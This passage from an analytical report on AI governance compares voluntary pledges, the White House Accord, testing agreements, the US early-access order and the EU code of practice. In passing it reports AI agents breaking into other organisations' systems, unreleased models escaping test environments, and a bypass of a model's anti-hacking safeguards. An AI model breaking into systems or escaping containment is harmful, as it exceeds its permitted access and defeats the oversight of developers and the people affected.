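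The Emirates have no such protection. The Commerce Department made the July rule without asking for public comment and could change it just as quickly. After a cut-off, chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working unless the United States had built in a way to disable them, but they would fall behind newer ones within a few years. Emirati investments in American data centres would still be in the United States. The Emirates could reduce this risk by linking each investment to a delivery of chips.

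### Whether consent was free

International law protects a weaker state against only the crudest pressure. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is entirely void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The coerced state can still object after going along with the treaty for a time. The convention does not apply to earlier treaties, such as those China calls unequal.

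During the negotiations, nineteen African, Asian and Latin American states proposed that "force" include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that nobody could define such pressure precisely, and that a state could use the rule to escape almost any treaty with a richer partner. The dispute threatened to wreck the conference. The nineteen gave up their amendment in return for a separate declaration that condemns economic coercion but does not void treaties obtained through it.

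An AI treaty would be void if a small state signed it because stronger states had threatened to bomb its data centres, but binding if they had threatened to cut off its chip supply. The same applies to the sanctions MIRI proposes for countries that refuse to join, which would be a permitted form of pressure.

The Emirates' consent looks free by the legal standard, since they had lobbied for the chips for years. They first argued against the war with Iran and joined it after Iran had attacked them. The doubts concern American consent. Days before Trump's inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats in Congress call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies, and nobody has shown that the money influenced the chip decision. Under Article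 50 of the convention, a state can disown a treaty if the other side corrupted its representative.

Since the law does not cover economic pressure, an evaluator has to judge it separately. A useful test is whether the weaker state could refuse without ending up worse off than before the proposal. An offer of extra chips passes because a state can refuse it and keep what it has, but the certification plan fails because refusing means losing existing trade. The result can depend on the date chosen for comparison. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips bound for the Emirates, mainly because it feared that China would get them. The Emirates have gained a great deal since 2024, but compared with 2022 they have given something in return for chips they used to buy freely.

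## Agreements between governments and AI developers

A government mostly has to ask a developer what its models can do, but it can order the developer to stop selling a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its newest models with a single unpublished letter, though the department knew far less about them than Anthropic did.

A developer can offer information, safeguards and access for testers. A government can offer market access, contracts, clear rules or forbearance (a decision not to regulate). Item-by-item reciprocity makes little sense here, since most governments have no frontier models to inspect and companies have no laws to relax. An evaluator has to ask what each side gives that it would not have given anyway, and who would find out if that side stopped giving it.

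### Voluntary pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to let outsiders attack their models before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models can and cannot do. They intended the promises to last until regulations covered the same issues. The commitments required nothing of the government, though the companies may have hoped it would be slower to regulate.

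In May 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, noted that they included Chinese and Emirati companies. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Before the next summit, in France, each company would publish a safety framework that explained how it manages severe risks and set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

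Four of the eight numbered Seoul commitments require a company to write down its thresholds, its safeguards, its procedure for when a model crosses a threshold, and the role of outsiders. Anyone can check these by reading the company's framework. The rest concern conduct that outsiders can see little of, such as assessing risks throughout a model's life and investing in safety. Outsiders also cannot easily check the promise to stop, because each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it.

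On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The table lists the companies' duties, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

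| Duty on each company | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Monitor models with "robust internal controls" | No, because nobody has defined "robust" |
| Make sure models do not hack other systems | Only a failure, if the victim or the company reports it |
| Empower an internal team to check the controls | No |
| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
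| Put an independent board committee in charge of oversight | Yes, if the company names the members |
| Meet the other companies regularly to set standards | Yes, if they publish the standards |

Outsiders could therefore check three of the six duties, but only to confirm that an auditor, a committee or a set of standards exists. No duty has a deadline, and the government has no duties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. The auditors are to assess whether the controls work as intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it intended.

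The accord probably changes little for a company that already had safety teams and outside testers. Its main value to the companies may be political, because it let the White House present self-regulation as the answer after months in which AI agents from several developers had broken into other organisations' systems. But the signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so it would be awkward for them to tell Congress later that independent audits are unworkable.

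*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements written before the accord, concluded that voluntary commitments by frontier developers had both the widest capability gap and the weakest design in its sample. It rated them as failing on four of six dimensions and strained on the other two, while the US regulator's approach to AI in medical products failed on none.

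### What compliance scores measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first full attempt to check whether companies had kept their 2023 pledges. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

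The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, for which the abstract gives an average of 17 percent and the results table 23 percent. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the firms with no points for weight security but the table shows with full marks. With only 16 companies and three indicators, moving one firm from no points to full marks changes the average by six points.

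These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could protect its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. Scores can also be too generous. Watermarking had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got their points without doing anything. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

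Even accurate scores would not show whether the pledges had changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's normal practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies report regularly on what they did to keep each pledge and whether they would have done it without signing.

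The nearest equivalent from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' general safety practices, not their compliance with the 2023 pledges. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The nine scores averaged about 1.3, or a D+, on a scale where an A is 4. Companies did worst on existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's, and six of the nine got an F in that area.

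The institute campaigns for strict action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. The grades also partly reflect openness. Five companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and the four that did not ranked lowest. Careless companies may be less likely to answer, or the four may have lost marks for not answering.

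The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November 2025 eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. The list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a group that tests frontier models, helps to explain the figure. Six companies had published nothing of the kind, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai. The pledge sets no penalty for failing to publish one.

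The Seoul signatories promised to explain changes to their frameworks publicly. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, checked how well developers do this by tracing 710 commitments through successive versions of their frameworks and comparing each material change with the company's own account of the revision. For 64 percent of the changes, a reader of that account would not have learned whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Counting vague mentions as disclosure lowers the figure to 30 percent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly announce 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Poor record-keeping alone would probably hide both kinds about equally.

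Two features of the method make these figures less certain. Zhu used a version of Claude for the first round of coding, though its developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study, and no other person checked the codes independently. Zhu also counted commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened, which raises the three-quarters figure somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the same trend in developers' most important promise, to pause on their own as models approach danger thresholds. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped this pledge, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that continue, so such a pledge needs either a government that enforces it on everyone or a developer willing to accept the loss.

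### Testing agreements

Under a testing agreement, a government institute examines a model itself instead of relying on what the company publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the US institute, now called CAISI, test their models before release since 2024, and other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Because of these agreements, Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for sharing information with the government. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models by arrangement with their developers.

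The exchange between government and developer is fairly balanced. The government learns what a model can do before criminals or rival states can use it, and the company gets free help from specialists, some with access to classified knowledge. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within a day of learning about them. The US government described the 2024 agreements as covering access, joint research and feedback, and they gave it no right to stop a release.

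Governments need agreements with developers mainly to test closed models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it, without any promise from Z.ai. But it could do so only once anyone could download the model, so pre-release access matters more when a developer plans to publish the weights.

A testing agreement may also bind only one part of a government. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off two models, although the same department had a testing agreement with it. An evaluator should therefore find out which officials have accepted a promise and who else can override it.

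### Early access to American models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models. Developers may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. In return, the government must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order may not be read as creating a mandatory licence.

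The length of the access period was negotiated. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026. Waiting out the whole period would use up about three-quarters of that lead at 90 days, a quarter at 30 and an eighth at 14. The added delay is shorter when the government tests a model while the company is still running its own tests.

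Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned 19 days later. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 was available only to approved American organisations.

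The public order ruled out licensing, which is hard to reconcile with the private letter's requirement for a licence. In late June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also judges the system to be involuntary in practice.

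Their argument is persuasive, but it does not show that the government was wrong to intervene. An anonymous White House official told Politico that officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate before using export controls. Anthropic answered that other available models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. The legal rules on coerced treaties do not protect companies, and governments regularly ban the sale of dangerous products. But a developer that agrees to early access should get some protection in return, and the June arrangement gave Anthropic none against a sudden ban.

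*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes judging such a system by whether it has published thresholds, fixed timelines, understandable outcomes and accountability. The June order sets a time limit for access, but the administration decided to keep the detailed framework secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. De Mooy notes that the government can keep its tests secret and still publish its thresholds. Export rules have long stated the strength of encryption that triggers a review, while the government's methods have stayed classified.

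The access period may also never start for a model that a developer keeps for its own use, because the period runs before the developer shares a model with trusted partners. Some of the models that escaped test environments in 2026 were unreleased. A government worried about such escapes needs access when a developer starts to use a model internally.

### The European code of practice

The European Union combined a binding law with a voluntary code of practice. Its AI Act has placed duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act until formal standards exist, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account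 when it sets a fine.

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes on detailed duties and gets legal certainty. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position. A company that refuses can still sell in Europe but must prove compliance another way, so its consent is freer than that of a developer in Washington that has just seen Anthropic lose two models.

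Many of the code's duties are specific enough to check. A signatory must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the records for at least five years. The Commission can check most of this, but the public cannot, because the reports go to regulators. Another weakness, according to Zhu, is that signatories do not have to list every changed commitment when they describe a revision to their safety framework, although they must give the Commission each new version. California requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change but does not require such a list either.

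| Arrangement | Developer gives | Government gives | Who can check the developer | If the developer breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and Seoul pledges | Safety practices, a published framework | No written duty | Anyone, but only what the company publishes | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Controls, an auditor, board oversight | No written duty | The auditor and the board | Bad publicity, perhaps a law later |
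| Testing agreements | Access before release | Expert feedback, confidentiality | The testing institute | It loses the testers' help |
| US early access | Up to 30 days' access | Confidentiality; no firm promise to allow release | The agencies involved | No stated penalty, but possibly an export ban |
| EU code | Reports, risk assessments, incident notices | Legal certainty, credit when it sets fines | The European Commission | Closer scrutiny, and fines if it also breaks the Act |

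### The same terms for every company

Identical commitments can burden some companies more than others. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking all 16 companies to make the same commitments in 2023, although some hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect. They recommend separate terms for each company or for each role in the supply chain. The 2026 accord has the same problem, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as Anthropic.

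Fixed costs also weigh more on small firms. An outside audit that costs $2 million a year takes 0.01 percent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 10 percent from one that earns $20 million. The largest developers might welcome a rule requiring every developer to pay for an audit, because it would keep out competitors.

Mistral, whose models are open-weight, complained to Axios that the safety index penalises open developers. Its customers decide how to adapt the models and can add their own controls. That is a fair objection to indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model. But it does not excuse Mistral from publishing the safety framework it promised in Seoul, which an open-weight developer can write as easily as a closed one. Assessing risks before release arguably matters more for an open-weight developer, because nobody can withdraw weights once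 they are published.

Developers' duties under the 2023 pledges also depended on which models the pledges covered. The July version applied to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company that always trailed the leaders would never have had to do anything. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a weak developer had duties whenever it improved, even if its new model was far less capable than a rival's old one.

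Legislators have mostly preferred thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and imposes stricter duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶. Every developer above it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. If Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is above the EU threshold but below California's.

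A compute threshold spares small firms most of the burden but becomes less accurate as training methods improve. A revenue threshold misses a well-funded start-up that sells nothing yet. It would make sense to base safety testing and incident reports on the model's capability, and paperwork and audit fees on revenue, since a developer's low revenue limits what it can spend on compliance but doesn't make its model safer.

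### Smaller governments

A government without export controls or a large market can still get a firm promise if it controls something the developer needs. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected because a charity controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that required the charity to add, within a year, one director who does not also sit on the company's board. The charity appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline.

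*OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum, since only two of the charity's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board. The critics are right that one appointment does not ensure independent oversight. But anyone can check whether OpenAI has met this duty, because it specifies a number and a date. If California had asked only for "independent oversight", as the White House Accord does, compliance would have been much harder to judge.

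Memoranda about using AI are usually vaguer. Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is voluntary and not legally binding. It commits the two sides mainly to explore uses of AI in public services and investment in data centres, and to exchange technical information with UK AISI. It would be hard to name a clear breach by either side. In February 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum with Rwanda on health, education and tools for government programmers. For a poor country, paid licences and training may be worth having even without a binding promise, but the developer gains users who will find it hard to switch.

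Such a government could put the promises it cares about in a purchasing contract, which a court can enforce, and pay in instalments as the company delivers. It could ask for notice before the developer changes or withdraws a model that hospitals depend on. After the June shutdown, it would also have to ask what happens if the developer's own government orders a withdrawal. Anthropic, for example, could promise Rwanda 90 days' notice in good faith and still be ordered to cut off access within 90 minutes. At the G7 summit in June, Emmanuel Macron warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both its customers abroad and its own AI companies, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.
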